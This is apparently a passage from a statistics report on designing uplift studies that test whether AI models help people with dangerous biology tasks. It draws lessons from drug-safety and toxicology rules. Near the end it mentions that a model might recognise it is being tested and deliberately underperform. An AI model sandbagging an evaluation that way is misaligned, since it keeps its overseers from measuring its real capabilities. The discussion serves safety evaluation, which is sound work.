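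A fixed threshold also creates an incentive to run small studies. Mudge and colleagues ask whether natural resource companies should be encouraged to run environmental studies too weak to detect anything but extreme damage. An AI developer that cut its groups from 25 people to 10 would lower the chance of detecting an uplift of 0.5 from 55% to 30%, while alpha stayed the same. With a threshold based on equal costs for false positives and misses, alpha would rise to 0.29, and the smaller study would still detect the uplift 71% of the time.

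The best argument for a fixed threshold such as 0.05 is that nobody can tune it to a particular model. With a flexible threshold, a developer who claims that the odds of uplift are 1 to 10 instead of even can lower alpha from 0.19 to 0.014, if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Benjamin and colleagues also say that readers benefit from a consistent benchmark.

If a developer commits to an alpha before the study, as Lakens and colleagues recommend, it can't adjust the threshold to fit the results, but it can still choose convenient assumptions when setting it. Aisbett reports that the epidemiologist Sander Greenland suggested other stakeholders may be better placed than researchers to judge the costs. For an uplift study, those could include biosecurity officials and independent evaluators, who would have to agree on the odds of uplift, the smallest uplift of concern and the cost ratio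 before recruitment began.

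## How drug safety and toxicology handle many tests

For decades, drug regulators have had to weigh false alarms about side effects, which can keep useful medicines from patients, against missed side effects, which can injure them. Their written guidance sets strict rules for claims that a drug works and much looser ones for signs that it does harm.

### Claims that a drug works

Much of this guidance builds on ICH E9, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. The FDA, the US drug regulator, issued its edition in September 1998.

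ICH E9 encourages companies to avoid multiple tests where they can, for instance by naming one key outcome. If several tests remain in a confirmatory analysis, the company has to state in advance how it will correct for them or why it doesn't need to. A company that uses one-sided tests should set alpha at half the usual two-sided level, which normally means 0.025. The Active Site trial used 0.05 for its one-sided tests.

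The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) explains that this strictness is meant to "minimize the chances of a false favorable conclusion", which is the error that would benefit the drug company.

Drug approval usually requires more than one trial. *Regulatory Issues with Multiplicity in Drug Approval and Current Controversies* (Benda, 2017), a personal account by someone at the German drug regulator, lists two large late-stage trials among the requirements. If each trial has a one-sided alpha of 0.025, a drug with no effect has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of succeeding in both.

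### Signs that a drug does harm

A drug can cause so many side effects that researchers can't list them all beforehand, and most trials are too small to detect the rare ones. For most trials, ICH E9 therefore recommends describing the safety data, with confidence intervals where they help, instead of relying on formal tests. Researchers can still calculate p-values for a large number of safety measures as what ICH E9 calls a "flagging device", to pick out differences that deserve a closer look.

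ICH E9 considers a correction for multiple tests appropriate if researchers test hypotheses about safety, but adds that the type II error, missing a real effect, "is usually of more concern". It also advises caution with uncorrected significant results. Correcting safety tests therefore follows the guideline, but reporting only the corrected results neglects its greater concern about type II errors.

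*Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), from the European Medicines Agency (then called EMEA), says that adjusting for multiple tests is generally "counterproductive" when the tests serve to flag possible risks. The agency accepts that leaving the tests unadjusted gives up control over false alarms, and it expects reviewers to judge each flag by what they already know about the drug's pharmacology.

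EMEA also considers p-values of very limited value for adverse effects, because a substantial difference is worrying whatever its p-value. By that reasoning, the size of the cell-culture gap in the Active Site trial would matter more than whether its p-value fell below 0.05.

The rules become strict again when a company wants to make a claim about safety. If researchers are scanning a trial for 200 possible harms, EMEA would let them flag a difference in liver damage without any correction. But if the company wants the label to say that its drug is gentler on the liver than a rival, EMEA treats liver damage like a primary measure of benefit. Under ICH E9, such claims should likewise have confirmatory evidence. The FDA's 2022 guidance similarly covers safety outcomes only if the company plans formal tests of them in advance.

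For safety, most trials aim to show only that a drug has no unacceptable problems compared with a placebo or another drug. ICH E9 recommends confidence intervals over hypothesis tests here, because they make it obvious when a trial has recorded too few events to support a firm conclusion. If none of 25 patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 11% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). The same limit applies if none of 25 volunteers with an AI model completes a dangerous task.

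The European drug industry federation, EFPIA, objected to the European position in its *Submission of comments on Guideline on multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2017), calling a draft revision's statement against adjustment "too strong". It pointed out that a false alarm can make a drug's risks seem to outweigh its benefits and so threaten its approval. It conceded that controlling the family-wise error rate could be too strict for safety data, and proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead, as the Benjamini–Hochberg method does.

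The companies have an interest in fewer alarms, but patients also lose if a false alarm keeps a good drug off the market. The proposal's weakness is that controlling the false discovery rate helps mainly when a drug has several real side effects. A safety analysis must not miss a drug's only side effect if it is serious, but when 99 other measures show nothing, Benjamini–Hochberg will usually compare that side effect's p-value with 0.05 ÷ 100, as Bonferroni would.

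According to Benda, the draft revision continued to describe adjusting safety flags as counterproductive. Eight years later, the European Medicines Agency's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) still listed the revision as ongoing, with a workshop on multiplicity planned for 2026.

### Cancer studies in animals

Regulators do tighten alpha in one search for harm, the rodent cancer studies that companies often have to run on drugs for long-term use. The standard programme uses rats and mice of both sexes. Each sex of each species has a control group and three dose groups, with 50 animals per group and 800 in total. Researchers follow the animals for two years, and pathologists then examine 30 or more tissues from each.

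The main US rules are in the FDA's *Statistical Aspects of the Design, Analysis, and Interpretation of Chronic Rodent Carcinogenicity* (2001), which the agency still lists as a draft. The FDA explains that small groups and low tumour rates in these rodent studies can hide a real carcinogen, but the number of comparisons makes chance findings very likely. Two species, two sexes and 30 tissues give 120 combinations. If every test were independent and had a 5% false-alarm rate, 99.8% of harmless drugs would appear to cause cancer in at least one combination.

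The FDA aims for an overall false-alarm rate of about 10%. Dividing that rate equally among 120 tests would give each test an alpha of about 0.0008. The FDA uses much looser thresholds, which depend on whether the tumour is rare (occurring in no more than 1% of untreated animals) or common.

| Test | Alpha for common tumours | Alpha for rare tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Trend across doses, standard programme | 0.005 | 0.025 |
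| Trend across doses, one two-year study plus a shorter one | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| High dose against control, standard programme | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A trend test checks whether tumours become more frequent as the dose rises. The FDA prefers it because it uses all the groups and is usually more powerful than comparing one dose with the control.

Rare tumours can be held to a weaker standard of evidence because they hardly ever cause false alarms. Suppose every animal has a 1% chance of developing a certain tumour and the drug has no effect on it. With 50 treated and 50 control animals, Fisher's test needs at least five treated animals with the tumour to reach significance at 0.05, even if no control animal has it. The chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 11,000 for each such tumour, so testing dozens of them adds almost nothing to the overall false-alarm rate. A stricter threshold would miss many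 more real effects. If the drug raises the tumour rate from 1% to 10%, Fisher's test detects the increase about 42% of the time at 0.05 and only 16% at 0.01.

The thresholds for comparing the high dose with the control come from the statistician Haseman's 1983 analysis of studies by the US National Toxicology Program. The FDA reports that they gave an overall false-alarm rate of 7% to 8% in the original analysis, and 10% to 11% in a later one that used newer data with higher tumour rates. Applying the same thresholds to trend tests roughly doubled the rate, so the FDA halved the thresholds for those tests. This brought the overall rate back to around 10% in simulations and in data from untreated animals.

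Researchers could calibrate uplift studies in the same way. If several studies gave the same tasks to people with only internet access, researchers could repeatedly split those people into two imaginary groups and count how often a set of thresholds produced a false alarm. This would show how strict the thresholds need to be, without assuming that the tests are independent or that each reaches its stated alpha. But different laboratories would have to share tasks and scores, and dangerous tasks are hard to share.

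The FDA tightens the significance threshold for cancer tests because a test that flagged nearly every drug would be useless. It still tolerates far more false findings of cancer risk than of benefit. The 10% rate of false cancer findings is four times the 2.5% chance that a single trial falsely shows a benefit, and about 160 times the chance that two trials both do.

*Recent Research Projects by the FDA’s Pharmacology and Toxicology Statistics Team* describes the false-alarm rate as mainly the producer's risk and the miss rate as mainly the consumer's. The agency's statisticians want the highest possible power at an overall false-alarm rate of about 10%. Some FDA scientists who were not statisticians wanted to count a tumour finding only if the trend test and the high-dose comparison were both significant, each at the threshold designed for using that test alone. The statisticians studied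 this practice, which undermines their aim.

The FDA statisticians simulated 36 scenarios 10,000 times each. The stricter rule increased the miss rate most, by as much as 153%, when the drug greatly increased tumour rates. Amazon's requirement that uplift appear in both new and revised plans has the same weakness. The statisticians did not think it unreasonable to want two kinds of evidence, but a joint rule needs looser thresholds to keep the same false-alarm rate.

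The same simulations showed a problem with using the study's own control group to classify tumours as rare or common. A tumour that normally affects 5% of animals will appear in none of 50 control animals about 8% of the time. Researchers would then call it rare and apply the looser threshold, just when the unusually low control rate makes a false alarm more likely. For tumours with a 5% background rate, this misclassification helped raise the false-alarm rate per test to about 0.015, three times the intended 0.005. The FDA recommends using data from earlier studies to classify tumours.

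When a study finds no increase in tumours, the FDA also checks whether the study could have detected one. Reviewers look at whether the doses were high enough and whether enough animals lived long enough to develop tumours. As a rule of thumb, about half of the 50 animals in each group should still be alive between weeks 80 and 90.

Before accepting a null result, reviewers of uplift studies could similarly ask how many people in the treatment group used the model, since some in OpenAI's study never did. They could also ask whether the tasks were so hard that almost everyone failed, as happened in the Active Site trial.

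### Reports after approval

Regulators keep looking for harms once a drug is on sale. The European Medicines Agency says it monitors medicines continuously and can learn of new risks from scientific studies and patient reports.

Analysts search databases of patient and doctor reports for combinations of drug and side effect that appear unusually often. They can't use these reports to calculate how often a drug causes a side effect, because nobody knows how many people had the same problem and did not report it. If 20 of 1,000 reports about a drug (2%) mention liver injury, compared with 0.5% of reports about other drugs, the ratio is 4, which would be high enough to attract attention.

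A high ratio is only a reason to investigate. A news story may have prompted more people to report liver injuries, or the disease the drug treats may itself damage the liver. Analysts read the individual reports and look for other evidence, and researchers may then compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not. Screening thousands of combinations is bound to produce false alarms, but these are tolerable because a high ratio leads first to an investigation, not to the drug's withdrawal.

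### How well the comparison fits AI

An uplift study resembles drug safety testing. In both, a missed danger may do more harm than a false alarm, and the company usually hopes to find nothing.

OpenAI corrected its tests for multiple comparisons, as a drug company would when claiming a benefit. If the study was meant as a tripwire, it resembled a flagging device, and EMEA would have advised against correction. If OpenAI wanted to support a claim that GPT-4 gives at most a mild uplift, the closest equivalent in drug regulation is a claim about safety. OpenAI would then need to strictly limit the chance of wrongly declaring the model safe, as in an equivalence test.

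In ICH E9, whether a choice of participants to analyse is conservative also depends on what the company wants to show. Trials of a drug's benefit usually analyse nearly everyone assigned to it, including people who did not take it as instructed. This tends to shrink the apparent effect, so it guards against exaggerating the benefit. In a trial meant to show that two treatments are equivalent, the same shrinkage makes them look more alike, and the guideline says that the analysis is generally not conservative. OpenAI's analysis included people who never used GPT-4, which was cautious for a claim of uplift but not for a claim of little uplift. The Active Site trial used the guideline's later addendum, ICH E9(R1), under which researchers should define exactly which effect they are estimating.

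The comparison is weaker on sample size, because most uplift studies are much smaller than the standard rodent programme. Copying toxicology's 10% false-alarm rate would help only a little. In the worked example with 25 people per group and five tasks, each test could use an alpha of 0.02 instead of 0.01, which would raise power from 29% to 39%.

Uplift studies also run fewer tests, so strict thresholds are less necessary. Five independent, uncorrected tests at the 0.05 level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm, compared with the 99.8% chance that toxicologists would face.

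Uncorrected flags are useful only if someone follows them up. A drug goes through further trials and then years of monitoring, but an uplift study may be the only trial of a model before its release, and newer models may replace that model before anyone can run another trial. Reports after release are also less informative for models than for drugs, because someone who uses a model to plan an attack, unlike a patient with a side effect, has every reason to hide it.

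A developer could plan the follow-up in advance. Suppose it tests five tasks with 25 people per group and flags any task with a one-sided p-value below 0.20. It then repeats each flagged task with 50 new people per group and a threshold of 0.05. The chance of wrongly confirming uplift on at least one task is at most 5 × 0.20 × 0.05, or 5%, the same limit as with Bonferroni. The chance of detecting an uplift of 0.5 standard deviations on a given task is about 66%, compared with 29% for the first study alone with a Bonferroni correction.

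Most of that gain comes from the extra people. A single study with 75 people per group and a Bonferroni correction would have about 77% power. But in the two-stage plan, the developer recruits more people only if it finds something to check, and each new volunteer learns about only the flagged tasks, not all five. The plan fails if the developer releases the model before the second stage, so the developer would have to commit to waiting.

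The last difference is that people outside the drug company check its analysis. The company has to specify its outcomes and tests in advance, and regulators review them. For rodent cancer studies, FDA statisticians reanalyse all the data themselves. Regulators can be flexible about safety results because people outside the company decide whether a flag is plausible and whether a difference is large enough to matter.

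No regulator routinely reviews the analysis plan of an uplift study or repeats its calculations. If developers treated every significant result only as a flag, they would also decide which flags to dismiss, and a company that wanted to release its model could usually find a reason to dismiss them. This is a serious argument for having developers commit to a fixed rule beforehand, even one that includes a correction. OpenAI released its raw data, so outsiders could do part of a regulator's work, but only after the company had published its conclusion.

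## Alternatives to correcting each test separately

The Bonferroni correction loses much of its power because it divides alpha among the tests, and stepwise corrections such as Holm's recover only a little of that power. If a developer fixes the decision rule in advance, researchers can avoid dividing alpha by combining the tasks into one score, testing them in a set order, using a statistical model to pool information across them, or following a lenient first study with a second one.

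Suppose the study with 25 people per group produces the results below. Scores on any two tasks correlate at 0.3, because some people do well on everything.

| Task | Observed uplift (standard deviations) | 90% interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 0.30 | −0.17 to 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Acquisition | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Magnification | 0.25 | −0.22 to 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Formulation | 0.70 | 0.23 to 1.17 | 0.007 |
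| Release | 0.15 | −0.32 to 0.62 | 0.30 |

With a Bonferroni correction, each test has to reach 0.01, so only formulation is significant.

### One composite outcome

Researchers who run a single test have nothing to correct. A composite outcome makes this possible by turning several measures into one score, which researchers name before they collect data. O'Brien (1984), in *Procedures for comparing samples with multiple endpoints*, compared several ways to do this with a Bonferroni correction, and recommended a method based on ranks for general use:

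1. On each task, rank all 50 people from lowest to highest, ignoring which group they are in.
2. Add up each person's five ranks.
3. Compare the two groups' rank sums with one test.

Ranks make it possible to combine measures with different scales, such as accuracy and time, and they keep one extreme score from dominating the total. The power is easier to calculate for a plain average of the five scores, each measured in standard deviations:

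1. The average has a variance of (1 + 4 × 0.3) ÷ 5 = 0.44, so its standard deviation is 0.66, compared with 1 for a single score.
2. If the model raises every score by 0.5, the average also rises by 0.5, which is 0.5 ÷ 0.66 = 0.75 of its own standard deviation.
3. With 25 people per group, that is 0.75 × √(25/2), or 2.67 standard errors. It exceeds the threshold of 1.645 by 1.02, so the power is about 85%.
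4. If the model helps with only one task, the average rises by 0.1, or 0.53 standard errors, and the power is about 13%.

A corrected test of one task has 29% power in both cases. For the composite, everything depends on how many tasks the model helps with:

| Tasks with an uplift of 0.5 | Power of the composite | Chance that Bonferroni detects at least one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 29% |
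| 2 | 28% | 46% |
| 3 | 48% | 57% |
| 4 | 69% | 64% |
| 5 | 85% | 70% |

The composite is better only if the model helps with at least four of the five tasks. O'Brien designed these tests for treatments that are better on every measure, and AI models may not fit that description. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes biological uplift as uneven across stages, with uplift in ideation already close to the most that existing tests can measure. In the hypothetical results, the average uplift is 0.30 with a p-value of 0.055, so the composite result is not significant despite the large gap in formulation.

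A developer who uses a composite score to show that a model is safe can miss a large uplift at one stage. An average uplift of 0.1 across five stages could mean an uplift of 0.5 at one stage and none at the others, so ruling out a large average does not rule out dangerous help.

The FDA warns that a composite can mislead if its parts differ greatly in importance and the treatment mainly affects the least important one. In one of its examples, a kidney trial counted whichever came first for each patient: a doubling of a blood marker of kidney damage, kidney failure or death. The doubling accounted for 52% of these first events and death for 29%. The agency therefore wants researchers to report each part as well as the composite.

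The Active Site trial used a different kind of composite, success at all three core tasks. This measure is suitable for asking whether a novice could do everything alone. It is less suitable for studying a group of attackers who lack only one skill, because help with that skill might hardly change how many novices complete all three tasks.

### Testing in a fixed order

Researchers can also rank the tasks before the study and test them in that order, each at the full 0.05 significance level, stopping at the first result that is not significant. This is the simplest form of gatekeeping, in which one test must give a significant result before the next is run.

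The method needs no correction to keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated. A false alarm can occur only if the result is significant on the first task in the order where the model gives no uplift, because testing would otherwise stop there or earlier. That happens at most 5% of the time.

The price is that a task's power depends on its place in the order. If the model gives an uplift of 0.5 on all five tasks, the chances of detecting it are:

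| Place in the order | Fixed order | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 29% |
| Second | 35% | 29% |
| Third | 24% | 29% |
| Fourth | 18% | 29% |
| Fifth | 14% | 29% |

A bad order can be much worse than this. If the model helps only with the task tested second, the study has less than a 5% chance of detecting it, because the second test counts only if the first gives a false positive. In an FDA example, a trial's first test has a p-value of 0.59 and its second has a p-value of 0.001. The second result does not count, although it would have been significant with a Bonferroni correction. If the hypothetical study tested ideation first, testing would stop there, and formulation could not be significant at any p-value.

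A developer that hoped for a null result could exploit this by putting first a task on which it expected no uplift. Someone independent should therefore choose the order or at least review it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes host a secure registry for uplift studies, with a review of the methods before data collection begins. The registry would also keep the details of dangerous tasks private.

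Researchers can reduce the dependence on order by splitting alpha between two tests. Suppose they test the composite and the stage they consider most dangerous at 0.025 each. The composite test has 76% power if the model helps equally with all five tasks, and the test of the most dangerous stage has 42% power if the model helps only with that stage. The chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. For a single small study, this seems a better compromise than a composite alone or five corrected tests, provided researchers can say beforehand which stage is most dangerous.

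### Hierarchical models

A Bonferroni correction requires stronger evidence that each effect differs from zero, but leaves the estimates unchanged. A hierarchical model treats the five true effects as related and pulls each noisy estimate towards a mean shared by all the tasks.

In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue that multilevel models usually make separate corrections unnecessary. They rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about false alarms than about getting an effect's direction or size badly wrong.

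For each task, the adjusted estimate is a weighted average:

Adjusted estimate = (M ÷ V + y ÷ S²) ÷ (1 ÷ V + 1 ÷ S²)

Here y is the observed uplift, S is its standard error, M is the shared mean and V is the variance of the true effects across tasks. In the hypothetical study, S² is 0.08 and the five results average 0.30. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2, so V is 0.04. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the correlation between the tasks' chance errors.

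- For formulation, the estimate falls from 0.70 to (0.30 ÷ 0.04 + 0.70 ÷ 0.08) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.04 + 1 ÷ 0.08) = 0.43.
- For acquisition, it rises from 0.10 to (0.30 ÷ 0.04 + 0.10 ÷ 0.08) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.04 + 1 ÷ 0.08) = 0.23.

Each estimate also becomes more precise because it now uses data from all five tasks. Its standard error falls from 0.28 to about 0.19, after allowing for uncertainty in the shared mean.

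Gelman and colleagues illustrate the effect with a study of coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, in eight high schools. One school's estimated gain of 28 points shrinks to 11, while another's estimated loss of 3 points becomes a gain of 6. They also simulated 1,000 similar studies in which the true effects differed only slightly between schools. Ordinary uncorrected tests found at least one significant difference between two schools in 47% of the simulations, and the hierarchical model found one in 5%. Only 63% of the significant differences from ordinary tests were in the right direction, compared with 89% of those from the hierarchical model.

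Those figures are for comparisons between schools. An uplift study compares the effect on each task with zero, and pooling gives less protection in that case. The estimate for acquisition rose from 0.35 standard errors above zero to about 1.2, entirely because of results on other tasks. If the model helps with four tasks and not the fifth, pooling will make it look more helpful on the fifth than it is. The Active Site trial's pooled estimate for its core sequence was higher than the observed result for the same reason.

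Pooling can also hide an AI model's help at a single critical stage. If the AI model raises formulation by 0.5 and has no effect on the other stages, the shared mean will be about 0.1 and the adjusted estimate for formulation will average only 0.23. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that pooling fits most naturally when every estimate measures the same phenomenon, such as the effect of one programme in several schools, and that outcomes of different kinds need a more careful statistical model. They add that ordinary corrections also treat every comparison alike.

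The analyst has to supply a prior, a judgment made before the study of how plausible different effects are. With only five tasks, this choice can change the estimates a great deal. The hypothetical results vary slightly less than expected from chance alone, so the data cannot show whether the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 or zero. If the standard deviation is zero, the estimate for every task is 0.30, and the gap in formulation is due to chance.

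A prior can favour a null result much more strongly than a correction for multiple comparisons does. Suppose an analyst doubts that the model helps, and so fixes the shared mean at zero and the standard deviation of true effects at 0.1. The estimate for formulation then falls from 0.70 to 0.08, and the observed gap would have to be 4.5 standard deviations for the estimate to reach 0.5. A result would have to be 4.9 standard errors above zero to give a 95% probability of any uplift. A Bonferroni correction would be that strict only with more than 100,000 tests.

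Strong scepticism is sometimes justified. Gelman and colleagues discuss a survey in which 52% of the babies of very attractive parents were girls, compared with 44% for other parents. The p-value was 0.015. But earlier research shows that sex ratios rarely differ by more than one percentage point, and a Bayesian analysis put the probability that very attractive parents are more likely to have girls at only 58%. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a new AI model. A prior based on past uplift trials would treat older models' failure to provide uplift as evidence that a more capable model won't provide it either. An analyst who uses a hierarchical model should therefore commit to the prior before seeing the data, and show how the estimates change under other reasonable priors.

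### A two-stage tripwire

OpenAI wanted its study to work as a tripwire, which can be sensitive if a second study checks each alarm. Suppose, as in the plan for following up safety flags, that the first study has 25 people per group and a threshold of 0.20, and that a significant result leads to a second study with new people and a threshold of 0.05. Here, though, the second study has 100 people per group instead of 50.

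1. If the model gives no uplift, the first study flags it 20% of the time, and the second confirms 5% of those flags. The overall false-alarm rate is 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%.
2. If the uplift is 0.5, the first study's result averages 1.77 standard errors and has to exceed only 0.84, so it flags the model about 82% of the time.
3. The second study detects the same uplift about 97% of the time.
4. The overall power is 0.82 × 0.97, or about 80%.

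If researchers screen five tasks this way, the family-wise error rate is still at most 5%, but the test for each task has 80% power instead of 66%.

For one outcome, a single study with 81 people per group and an alpha of 0.01 would have the same power and false-alarm rate as the two-stage plan, and would always need 162 participants. The two-stage plan needs 90 on average if the model is harmless and about 215 if the uplift is 0.5, so it requires fewer participants on average when the chance of uplift is below about 58%. With five tasks the saving is smaller, because the screen would flag at least one task for about 56% of harmless models.

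Most of the lost power comes from the first study, which misses 18% of real uplifts of this size. Raising its threshold to 0.40 would increase overall power to 91% and the false-alarm rate to 2%. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift of concern. Without more people, the screen could meet that standard only by flagging about 60% of harmless models.

The error rates multiply only if the two studies' errors are independent. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI systems that look for security flaws, does the same calculation for two automated judges. When 5% of the suspected flaws are real, the second judge raises the share of alarms that are genuine from 14% to 57%, but it adds nothing if it always repeats the first judge's errors.

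Repeating an uplift study with new volunteers protects against an unlucky sample, but not against a marking scheme that rewards long answers. A model might also recognise that it is in a trial and perform below its ability, and both studies could then miss the same uplift. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests this behaviour as a possible reason for a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results.

The second study also takes time. The eight-week Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. While the trial was running, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. If two trials of that length ran in a row, newer models could easily replace the one being tested before the second trial ended.

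Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a faster screen. Researchers would use data from past trials to estimate how scores on standard AI tests relate to human uplift, then forecast each new model's uplift from its scores. They would run a trial as an occasional check, or when the forecast crossed a preset threshold. So far there are few trials to learn from, and the relationship may not hold for new kinds of model. Hong and colleagues warn that test scores may overstate how much a model helps in a real laboratory. For a screen, overestimating uplift is safer than underestimating it, because it leads to unnecessary trials rather than missed dangers.

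A developer also has to decide what to do with a flagged model while the second study runs. If the probability of uplift was 50% before the screen, a flag raises it to about 80%. If the odds were 1 to 10, a flag raises the probability to 29%. Both figures are high enough to justify temporary precautions, such as limiting access to vetted users, keeping filters on dangerous biology questions and monitoring use more closely. The precautions should be practical to apply often, because the screen will flag one in five harmless models.

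They should begin automatically and stay in place until the second study is finished. Otherwise, a developer could release the model and postpone the study indefinitely. A non-significant second result should not be enough to lift them. The developer could instead be required to show that the alarm was false by running an equivalence test on the same data. With 100 people per group, that test has about a 97% chance of ruling out an uplift of 0.5 if the model truly gives no uplift.

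If a model had even odds of giving an uplift of 0.5 before the screen, it still has an 18% chance of doing so after passing. Passing is therefore a reason to skip the second study, but not to announce that the model is safe.

### Reporting every result

Whichever method researchers choose, they can publish enough detail for readers to apply a different one. Besides exact p-values and intervals, Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to report each effect in its original units and each group's size, mean and standard deviation, which others need to combine studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, notes that human uplift studies have no reporting standards of their own and suggests borrowing from clinical trials.

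Papers should report uncorrected p-values along with any corrected ones. Readers can apply a Bonferroni correction themselves by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests, but they can't always recover the original p-values from corrected ones. In a family of five tests, for example, Bonferroni turns both 0.25 and 0.90 into 1, because corrected p-values are capped at 1.

The intervals are even more useful for judging safety. In the hypothetical study, the interval for every task extends above 0.5, so a reader who considers an uplift of 0.5 dangerous can see that the study has not ruled it out on any task, including the four with non-significant results.

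Even with full reporting, the developer's decision can depend on the choice of statistical method. Formulation is significant with a Bonferroni correction for five tests, but not at the 0.005 threshold that Kelly and colleagues recommend. The composite narrowly misses significance, testing in a fixed order that starts with ideation stops after the first test, and screening at 0.20 flags three tasks for further study. A developer who chose among these methods after seeing the results could defend either releasing the model or holding it back.

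*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* identifies the lack of well-defined criteria as a weakness of earlier uplift studies. Before recruiting anyone, a developer should publish or register one rule that specifies the test, the threshold and the action that will follow. Readers who prefer a different threshold can still apply it to the published results, but the developer can't switch to a more convenient one.
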